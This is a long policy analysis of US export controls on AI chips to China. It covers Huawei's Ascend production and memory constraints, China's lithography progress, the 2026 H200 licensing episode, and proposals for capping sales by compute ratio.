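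Only foreign governments can routinely inspect data centres and company records on their own territory. Singapore has already helped with the Megaspeed inspection. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. These countries also want the investment that data centres bring, which strict enforcement could drive away. The Commerce Department says it may respond with measures such as import restrictions if governments tolerate evasion. Fedasiuk expects that Washington may need to look beyond the five countries in the rule, since smugglers and data-centre operators can move elsewhere.

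## The argument that containment is only a stopgap

Even a perfectly enforced ban on American chip sales could not stop China from making its own chips. Jensen called restriction "a delaying action at best" in April 2025, the week the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. Jensen argued that the long contest depends on which country trains more people, builds more infrastructure and gives more of its researchers access to powerful computers, and a ban on chip sales does not help the United States do any of these.

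Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that chips will remain a chokepoint. Smuggling grows with demand, developers increasingly improve their models through better methods instead of more chips, and much of the economic benefit will go to whoever deploys smaller, cheaper models. Chatham House would add other controls, such as limits on who can query advanced models and checks on who accesses them through the cloud, because a rival would find several barriers harder to get around than one.

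The stopgap argument contains two claims that need to be tested separately. The first is that China will eventually make what the United States refuses to sell it. The second is that controls make this happen sooner by speeding up indigenisation, China's effort to replace foreign chips, tools and software with its own. If only the first claim is true, controls delay China with little downside, and the remaining question is how long the delay lasts. If the second is also true, controls shorten the delay they are meant to create.

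### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute, so its production is a good test of the first claim. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so the gap in computing power is wider, at 880,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch's ranges.

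Even 4 per cent overstates what China can make by itself, because many of these chips use foreign memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

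The last column counts each Ascend 950 as 0.5 H100e and each 910C as 0.76, a figure from Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The column totals 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch's total. Chips with Chinese memory of any kind contribute about 500,000 H100e, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output, and those with Chinese HBM contribute half of 1 per cent.

Some of the logic dies also came from abroad. Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company, according to Epoch, and many 910Cs reportedly contain TSMC dies.

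### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently Huawei's main constraint. It accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), and three foreign companies make 97 per cent of it. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the American ban took effect, more than half of them in the month between its announcement and its start. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

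CXMT is supposed to replace those imports. In April, ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that the company kept postponing mass production of HBM3, when its foreign rivals had already moved on to newer generations. By autumn CXMT was making small quantities of the more advanced HBM3E. But The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that only 20 to 30 per cent of those chips work, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. It also cites one person familiar with the tests, who said the chips performed more like HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume.

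In February, AI Frontiers estimated that Chinese factories could make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, several times Epoch's figure. The delays and poor yields reported since then favour Epoch's estimate. Even the equivalent of 600,000 H100s would be less than 3 per cent of Nvidia's output.

### Transistors, packaging and software

Even if China had all the memory it wanted, its chips would still be weaker, because SMIC cannot print circuits as fine as TSMC's. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that SMIC's DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this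 twofold advantage through 2030, since both companies are improving.

Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20 per cent, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. The difficulty is defects. If they fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A that have none is

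e^(−DA)

If 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre smartphone dies work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. This is why Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two dies of about 400 square millimetres, instead of the two of about 665 in the 910C. Combining more small dies avoids some of that waste, but one packaging failure can then ruin several good dies and their memory. China does have experienced packaging companies, and American rules leave much of the equipment they need uncontrolled.

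Software determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed developers can use. Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. This weakness may be the easiest to fix, because fixing it requires no banned equipment. DeepSeek designed V4, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips, and such work exposes faults that Huawei can correct.

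Huawei's newest design also links 8,192 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. The larger size helps with some models, but a message between distant chips has to cross several shared links, which can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well the system handles this congestion.

### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch bases its forecasts on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) China can make. It assumes that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and that Huawei will get about two-thirds of the HBM produced.

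| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Just under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | About 11 million | 11% |
| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Output based on Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, but Nvidia's total would grow to nearly 100 million H100e. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which together give it nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 its memory advantage would fall to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte would grow to nine times, so it would still have about 100 times as much compute. Huawei's weak chips would then limit it almost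 as much as its shortage of memory.

The smuggling scenario is an extreme test. The extra memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch calls the quantity implausible.

The 1 per cent forecast may be too low for Huawei's total output, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which provide most of the domestically supplied compute in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* sets out Huawei's September roadmap, which includes an Ascend 960PR with memory a quarter as fast as the 960DT's. Huawei therefore seems likely to keep using slower memory at least through 2027. Chips with slower memory process a user's question well but generate the answer slowly.

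For the 2030s Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its name for stacking two or more layers of logic. Each layer still has SMIC's large transistors, but more of them fit in the same area, and some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across the chip. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Huawei's Mate 90 Pro Max, launched in October, already contains a processor built this way. Huawei says folding raised the chip's density by 54 per cent and cut its power use by 41 per cent.

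An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. If 70 per cent of small dies work, both dies will be good in about half of all random pairs. With 800-square-millimetre dies, of which 12 per cent work, both will be good in fewer than 2 per cent of pairs. Testing dies before joining them would reduce the waste. Heat is also a problem, because an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend chip for 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack much denser logic in 2028.

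### Horinger and McGuire's assessment

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a check on these production estimates. Epoch measured its cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power the site could use, and inferred that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Xataka points out that the campus has plenty of electricity, so its limit must be the supply of chips.

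Two of the site's buildings also show how slowly the chips are improving. According to Epoch AI, the building that opened in August 2026 added about 40,000 H100e and needed 83 megawatts. The one due in February 2028, which will use Ascend 950s, should add 37,000 H100e but need 135 megawatts.

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached similar conclusions in December 2025, using assumptions deliberately generous to Huawei. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its compute output would fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. McGuire took this as evidence that the controls were working. Epoch later estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026, which is between McGuire's central estimate of one million and the generous case of two million.

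One of McGuire's forecasts already looks too pessimistic about China's progress. McGuire expected Huawei's first chip more powerful than the H200, the Ascend 960, at the end of 2027. Huawei now plans to sell the 960DT in the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. On paper, it will match the H200's FP8 speed and have twice the memory bandwidth. That would put Huawei about three years behind Nvidia by that comparison, although the launch date doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make.

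### Signs that China is catching up

Chinese companies now buy far more domestic chips. The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic designs would take half of China's AI chip market in 2026, and Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei estimates that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, though Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that the company gave no sales figures. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch's estimate for all 950DT production in 2026.

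Market share is a poor measure of capability here, because a domestic supplier's share rises automatically when imports stop. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that the company couldn't meet even Chinese demand and had no plans for large-scale exports. Chinese chip designers have also raised prices by 20 to 50 per cent, partly because memory has become expensive.

Progress in lithography is more significant, because better machines would eventually ease several shortages at once. In July 2026, news emerged that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type that Chinese plants use. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) notes that only a month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. The Shanghai company planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for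 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at 130 a year. Whether the forecast was wrong depends on what counts as commercial scale, but the first machines came sooner than many expected.

No chipmaker has confirmed using the new machines in production. Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* explains that a factory normally needs about a year to evaluate an unfamiliar lithography machine and at least one more to approve it for particular layers of a chip. The investment bank UBS expects China to mass-produce immersion DUV machines within two to five years but doesn't consider EUV feasible in the next decade.

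China has an EUV prototype, built in secret by early 2025, that has produced EUV light but no chips. In October 2026, Landau Flint, a company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai. Its staff said series production was three to five years away, according to iXBT's *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). One of the company's smaller sources produces a little over 15 watts, whereas a commercial machine needs hundreds. The light source is only one of the three main parts of an EUV machine, so even if Landau Flint meets its schedule, a complete production machine could take much longer.

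CXMT may progress faster because it has a lot of money. It made $19.6 billion in profit in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from ordinary memory, and is building two more plants. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* reports that it also raised $8.6 billion when it listed in Shanghai in July, but that people familiar with its work think it is three to five years behind the leaders.

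All this supports the claim that China will eventually make much of what it now lacks, but not that it will do so before 2030.

### Whether the controls speed China up

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates that public funding since 2014 has come to $150 billion. The government wanted domestic firms to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by the end of 2025. They reached only about 30 per cent, partly because Chinese companies preferred foreign chips and tools, which were usually better.

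According to CSIS, the controls changed those companies' incentives. A buyer that might lose its foreign supplier at any time has reason to accept a worse domestic product, and the domestic maker can use the revenue and feedback to improve it. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. DeepSeek's move to Huawei fits this pattern. ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative to big US tech* argues that DeepSeek had no choice, because no new advanced American chips were reaching China.

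The timing makes this mechanism believable, but it doesn't show how much of the change the controls caused. Demand for AI chips surged in the same years, and Beijing issued orders of its own. In 2024 it reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. When Washington agreed to allow sales of H200 chips, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them unless absolutely necessary. Beijing can therefore guarantee customers for Huawei even when American chips are available. Some of the growth in toolmaking also serves plants that make older kinds of chips, so it is weak evidence about AI.

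Export controls also include policies with opposite effects on Huawei. Banning sales of finished chips to China gives Huawei customers, while banning sales of memory and lithography machines limits how many chips it can make for them. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand now mainly raises its prices. Higher prices help pay for new plants, so the extra demand could matter more later, when memory is less scarce.

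Even on the extreme assumption that Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls, they take about twice as much compute from China in 2026 as they give it. On that assumption, China gains 880,000 H100e, or about 1.1 million if the same is true of its other chip designers. But forecasts of what Chinese companies would buy if sales were unrestricted start at about two million H200s for the year, each worth one H100e, and McGuire's scenario has three million.

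The long run could be different, because buying chips adds to China's supply once, while a factory keeps producing and improving. At two million H200s a year, China would buy ten million from 2026 to 2030. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 alone. Ignoring Huawei's smaller output in earlier years, China would have more chips by 2030 with the controls than with sales if the controls had caused more than 83 per cent of that production at the low end, or 56 per cent at the high end. Nobody has measured the share, but more than half seems high given China's spending and ambitions before the controls. The share needed would fall each year after 2030, unless China would have bought many more American chips by then. Sales might also slow Huawei by taking its customers, which is a separate argument for allowing them.

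### A study of controls and open models

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) asked whether American restrictions had a different side effect, that of encouraging Chinese developers to work with open models, which they can run and modify without permission from a foreign company.

The researchers counted how often developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, copied projects in the five weeks before and after four American policy events. Three were export controls from 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the fourth was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking. Weekly copies per project related to language models rose by 0.143 among developers the researchers classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. Comparing these changes with those in other software projects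 helps to rule out causes that affected all Chinese programmers equally.

That design can't rule out the effects of other events in AI. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, within five weeks of that month's export controls, and would have attracted Chinese developers even without them. The study also infers developers' countries from the time of day they were active, treating activity up to the 17th hour as Chinese and later activity as American. If those hours are in universal time, as GitHub's records usually are, the Chinese group includes much of the European working day and the American morning.

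Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese papers on saving compute increased relative to American ones after 2022. But they counted papers instead of measuring each topic's share of the total, so the general growth of Chinese AI research could explain some of the increase. They say only that containment is "associated with" these changes. The study makes it plausible that controls pushed some developers towards open models, which have since become popular abroad, but it doesn't test whether controls helped China to make better chips.

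### How long the delay may last

Epoch thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch Nvidia by 2030, and given the outlook for EUV, Huawei's chips will probably remain weaker for some years after that. But the benefit to the United States could shrink long before China reaches parity. In 2026, a developer limited to Huawei's output would have about 1/26 as much new compute as one supplied by Nvidia. That would put it about 15 months behind, by the formula used earlier and assuming effective compute grows 14-fold a year. If Huawei reached the middle of Epoch's optimistic range in 2030 while Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level, the disadvantage would fall to sevenfold and the lag to nine months. Nvidia's output will probably keep growing, so the real lag should be longer.

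The delay may end sooner for uses of AI that depend on China's total compute rather than on how it compares with that of the United States. In the same optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 would be between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's total output in 2026. That could be enough to train models well beyond today's and run them for a great many users.

Washington could end the delay early by selling chips freely. Foreign memory is another weak point. In late 2024 and early 2025, Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so Chinese buyers could import the package legally and remove the memory.

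China could also shorten the delay on its own. If CXMT raised its yield from 25 per cent to SK Hynix's 70, it would get almost three times as much usable HBM from the same wafers. AI Frontiers cites an analysis suggesting that CXMT has stockpiled enough equipment to expand HBM production through 2026 or 2027. After that, it will need either more foreign machines, which the MATCH Act would restrict, or Chinese ones that work reliably in a factory.

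## The argument for selling chips to China

Selling AI chips to China gives Chinese developers more compute immediately. Supporters of sales, above all Nvidia, which would earn the money, expect four benefits to outweigh that cost:

1. American chips take customers from Huawei in its home market, which leaves Huawei less revenue and experience for improving its own chips.
2. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also use its programming software, CUDA, so switching to another supplier later is expensive.
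3. The revenue pays for American research.
4. The United States gains leverage over China, because it can stop the sales.

The argument doesn't need all four to be true, but the true ones have to be worth more than the compute China gains.

Jensen Huang and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, want chip sales to keep Chinese developers "addicted" to parts of the American AI stack, according to Paul Triolo's Asia Society essay, *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*. Huang adds that nearly half the world's AI developers are in China, so software they write for Huawei's chips could also help Huawei compete abroad. Triolo is sympathetic to this view and works for a business consultancy.

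### What Chinese revenue does for American research

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* estimates what American chip companies would lose if they could sell nothing to China. China bought $151 billion of chips of all kinds in 2024, and American companies supplied about half. A complete break would therefore cost them about $77 billion in sales in the first year, or 24 per cent of their revenue. ITIF assumes that research spending would fall in proportion to sales. Since the industry spends 17.7 per cent of its revenue on research and development, that spending would fall by about $14 billion, or 24 per cent of its 2024 level.

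This scenario is far more drastic than any actual policy. It includes memory, sensors and chips for cars. ITIF itself notes that Washington has imposed only limited controls. In its mildest scenario, American companies lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue and cut research by just over $1 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026. At ITIF's ratio, that would pay for about $425 million of research, or $1.7 billion over a year, 3 per cent of what the industry spent on research in 2024. Winning the whole $50 billion market that Huang describes would pay for nearly $9 billion of research.

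The model gives less support to the claim that bans mainly help Chinese chipmakers. Of the $77 billion in lost sales, Chinese companies gain only $9 billion, while South Korean companies gain $21 billion and European ones $15 billion. But ITIF divides the lost sales by each country's share of the world market in 2022, which is a poor guide to AI chips. Nvidia's main rival in the open market is AMD, which faces the same controls, so Huawei would probably gain a larger share of the lost AI sales.

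CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence that the controls had done so. It sorted 30 large chip companies into those affected by the controls and the rest, based on what their managers had told investors, then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each rule. After the October 2022 rule, spending rose by 68 per cent at the affected companies and 27 per cent at the others. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, it rose by about 30 per cent in both groups.

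Both studies could be right, because a company's research spending can rise under a ban but still be lower than it would have been without one. For example, a company that earns $20 billion in China and $80 billion elsewhere, and spends 18 per cent of the total on research, has a research budget of $18 billion. If a ban ends its sales in China while its other sales grow by half to $120 billion, the budget rises to $21.6 billion. With the Chinese sales, it would have been $25.2 billion, so the ban reduced research spending by $3.6 billion.

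CSIS used the unaffected companies to allow for such growth, but the comparison is weak because the companies affected in 2022 mostly supplied AI data centres, a market that grew much faster than the rest of the industry. CSIS names this as one possible explanation for its result, along with government subsidies and the high profits of market leaders. The rule also left much of the Chinese market open, since Nvidia could still sell weakened chips there for most of the next two years. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a company loses the Chinese market altogether.

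American makers of chipmaking equipment may have suffered more than chip designers. Triolo thinks the controls will cripple them, partly because Chinese factories that cannot buy their machines turn to Chinese rivals. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited by both Triolo and CSIS, associated export controls since 1997 with lower profits and employment at American suppliers. But those findings cover all industries, few of which had anything like the AI boom to make up for lost customers.

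Nvidia's own results are a better test of the effect of losing the Chinese market. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. That revenue had almost disappeared by March 2026, yet Nvidia had just reported 73 per cent growth in total revenue and forecast 77 per cent for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre revenue from China. In November the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new limits on renting chips abroad could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Nvidia replied that its order backlog was large enough to prevent any effect on total revenue.

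As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, selling to China mostly changes who gets the chips and adds little money for research. American buyers may also have to wait longer. Chinese revenue would matter much more if demand elsewhere fell, or if Nvidia could make extra older chips without using capacity needed for newer ones.

### The H200 decision and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would consider applications case by case, instead of normally refusing them, for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200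 and AMD's MI325X both qualified.

The exporter must certify that its sales of a chip to China will not exceed half the number it has shipped for use in the United States, and show that the exports won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users based in China or several other countries. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

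The 25 per cent payment is a tariff. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a presidential proclamation taxes the chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. Chips made in Taiwan therefore travel to China through the United States, where the government can tax and inspect them. The tariff reduces the money that sales provide for research unless Nvidia can pass it on to its customers.

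### Licences, orders and deliveries

Chinese companies seemed eager to buy. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to send 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock. In January 2026 Beijing gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 chips between them. But on 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

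Both governments contributed to the delay. Wang and Delach write in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that the State Department held up exports by pressing for tighter conditions. In March, Huang said Nvidia had received Chinese purchase orders and was restarting production (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*, 2026). By May, about ten Chinese companies had American licences but no chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds that buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which was reacting to unspecified changes on the American side.

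The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures on 19 November. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips, and by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon lists both companies as tied to the Chinese military. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) notes that the records listed several of the largest approved orders as not shipped.

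Deliveries began in the summer. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* in Tom's Hardware. China's economic planning agency had set up its own system for approving each purchase. In November, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA, said that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong without approval to enter the mainland.

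| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by Nvidia and AMD | More than 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Licensed by Washington | 879,868 | By 11 May 2026 |
| Beijing's permission for three companies to buy | More than 400,000 | January 2026 |
| Reportedly stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Known to have reached mainland companies | About 10,000 each for several companies | By November 2026 |

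The Hong Kong figure, which comes from two unnamed people, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. An eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 in China in autumn 2025, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of quarterly sales would cover about 64,000 chips, a tenth of the reported stockpile. The $2.4 billion may also include other chips, because it covers all licensed Hopper products, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sales, or the stockpile was smaller than reported.

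On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these products to China and left them out of its sales forecast. The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company raised its sales forecast for 2027 on the same day. Nvidia's statement came the week after Huang resigned and a day after the administration announced the new limits on renting chips abroad, so Beijing's resistance was only one of several possible causes.

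### Whether the H200 displaced Chinese chips

A few tens of thousands of H200s can't have taken many customers from Huawei, which expected to sell far more chips than that in 2026. But that doesn't show that Chinese companies preferred Huawei's products, because demand for Nvidia's seems to have remained strong. By the end of October, an H200 server cost three times as much in China as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that export rules allow. The cards were worth over $35 billion at list price, though some may not be delivered.

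Beijing restricted the purchases partly because it accepts the displacement argument. Wang and Delach reviewed articles in Chinese state media and other outlets that reflect official thinking, and found that opponents of buying H200s feared imports would take sales and practical experience from Chinese chipmakers just when they needed both. Officials considered requiring companies to buy a certain number of domestic chips with every H200. American sales could therefore hurt Huawei as Huang expects, but only if the Chinese government allowed them. Even then, they would take few customers from Huawei until it could fill its existing orders.

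Beijing also seems to want H200s mainly where domestic chips are weakest. CNA cites a report in The Information that officials might allow fewer than 200,000 for training, while telling companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. For the United States, this is close to the worst way for China to buy American chips, because it would relieve a serious shortage for Chinese developers and leave Huawei the part of the market where it competes best.

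### Dependence on Nvidia's software

The case for CUDA is stronger. A developer who leaves Nvidia has to rewrite and test code, retrain engineers and do without the many tools that other CUDA users have built. The state newspaper People's Daily has warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers, according to Wang and Delach. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia after failing to train R2 on Huawei's chips, which supports the warning.

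Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, buy smuggled ones, or still use chips from before the controls also sustain this dependence by writing for CUDA. Legal sales would increase the number of developers using CUDA, but the size of the benefit depends on how many would otherwise have moved to Huawei.

The argument also depends on whether Beijing lets companies rely on one supplier. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues that China buys foreign technology to learn from it and then build its own. China can train its current models on Nvidia's chips and still pay engineers to improve Huawei's software. Dependence would then give the United States some time, but Chinese developers would have better hardware in the meantime.

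The H200 episode was too short to test any of this, because developers take years to change platforms and few Chinese companies had received the chips when Nvidia stopped shipping them. The episode does show that the Chinese government was willing to leave its developers short of compute to avoid relying on American chips. A more dependable American offer might have changed that decision. Or Beijing may have been holding out for better chips, as Michael Horowitz suggests in the same Council on Foreign Relations collection.

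### Using sales as leverage

Chip sales give Washington leverage if losing the next delivery would hurt China. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2025) suggested using export licences this way. The Commerce Department could approve a small batch of chips and release the next only after Beijing made progress on something Washington wanted, such as exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars and missiles. Phillips-Robins noted that the administration had announced millions of chips for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, then approved only 35,000 six months later.

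But using the threat encourages the customer to find another supplier. When the Trump administration stopped H20 sales without warning in April 2025, it stranded Chinese companies that had designed systems around the chip. Chinese commentators now cite this as a reason to distrust the H200. According to Triolo, Beijing also reacted badly to talk of addiction and probably told companies not to buy the H20 even after sales resumed.

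The inspections may have added to the distrust. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. The requirement that every H200 pass through the United States made the sales easier to defend in Washington, but it gave the regulators another reason to worry about tampering.

The threat of a ban also gives the US leverage only over future deliveries, because chips already in China would keep working. A large sale therefore weakens the threat, but China would have little to lose from a ban if the US had sold it only a few chips.

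### Limiting the number or the quality

Phillips-Robins, who advised the commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, argues that the number of chips sold matters more than the model. The H200 is only about 30 per cent more powerful than Huawei's 910C, but selling China millions of H200s would greatly reduce the American advantage in compute. Selling a couple of hundred thousand would do much less harm, particularly since some would replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented.

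In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, an article for AI Frontiers, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) propose limits on both the quality and the number of chips sold. America would sell only chips about as good as the best that China makes in commercial quantities, and would keep its total compute at roughly eight or nine times China's. They consider the January rule too generous because its cap could allow sales of as many as two million chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, would allow sales only while America had at least ten times China's compute.

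Triolo's "sliding scale" instead follows the frontier of the whole industry. As Nvidia introduced new generations, the government would raise the threshold for what counts as advanced, and American companies could sell anything below it. Triolo suggests setting the threshold at Nvidia's Rubin generation or the one planned after it, which would apparently allow sales of Blackwell. American progress would then automatically let China buy better chips, whereas Phillips-Robins and Tan's system would allow this only as China's own industry improved.

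A quality limit has to cover memory as well as processing. The H20 has a fifth of the 910C's processing power but about 25 per cent more memory bandwidth, so a limit on processing alone would allow sales of a chip that is better for inference than any Huawei can make.

The limit on numbers is easier to follow with an example. If the United States has U of compute, China has C, and the target ratio is r, then the permitted exports are

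U / r − C

Suppose the United States has 20 million H100e and China two million. A target of eight to one allows China 2.5 million in total, so American companies could sell it 500,000 H100e. That would be 500,000 H200s, or about 660,000 chips of the 910C's quality. Now suppose that a year later the United States has 40 million and China, without any imports, has three million:

| Target ratio | Permitted exports at first (H100e) | Permitted a year later (H100e) |
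|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | None | 1 million |
| 9 to 1 | 220,000 | 1.4 million |
| 8 to 1 | 500,000 | 2 million |

Letting the ratio fall from ten to eight would shorten the American lead by only about a month, according to the formula used earlier, if effective compute grows 14-fold a year. If China had instead received all 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell, the ratio would have fallen below four and the lead would have shrunk by four to five months. Chinese companies might find the smaller quota worth having, and Nvidia would keep some customers. But the quota grows quickly while America is building data centres faster than China. After a year, the eight-to-one target would allow China about as many H200s as it would buy without a limit, according to some forecasts.

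The weakest part of the scheme is measuring C. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips alone is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the two million in the example includes the central estimate, using the low end instead would raise the first-year quota at eight to one from 500,000 to 870,000, while using the high end would reduce it to zero. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the present ratio between nine and 12 to one, but Epoch estimates about seven to one, which would rule out sales under every target in the table.

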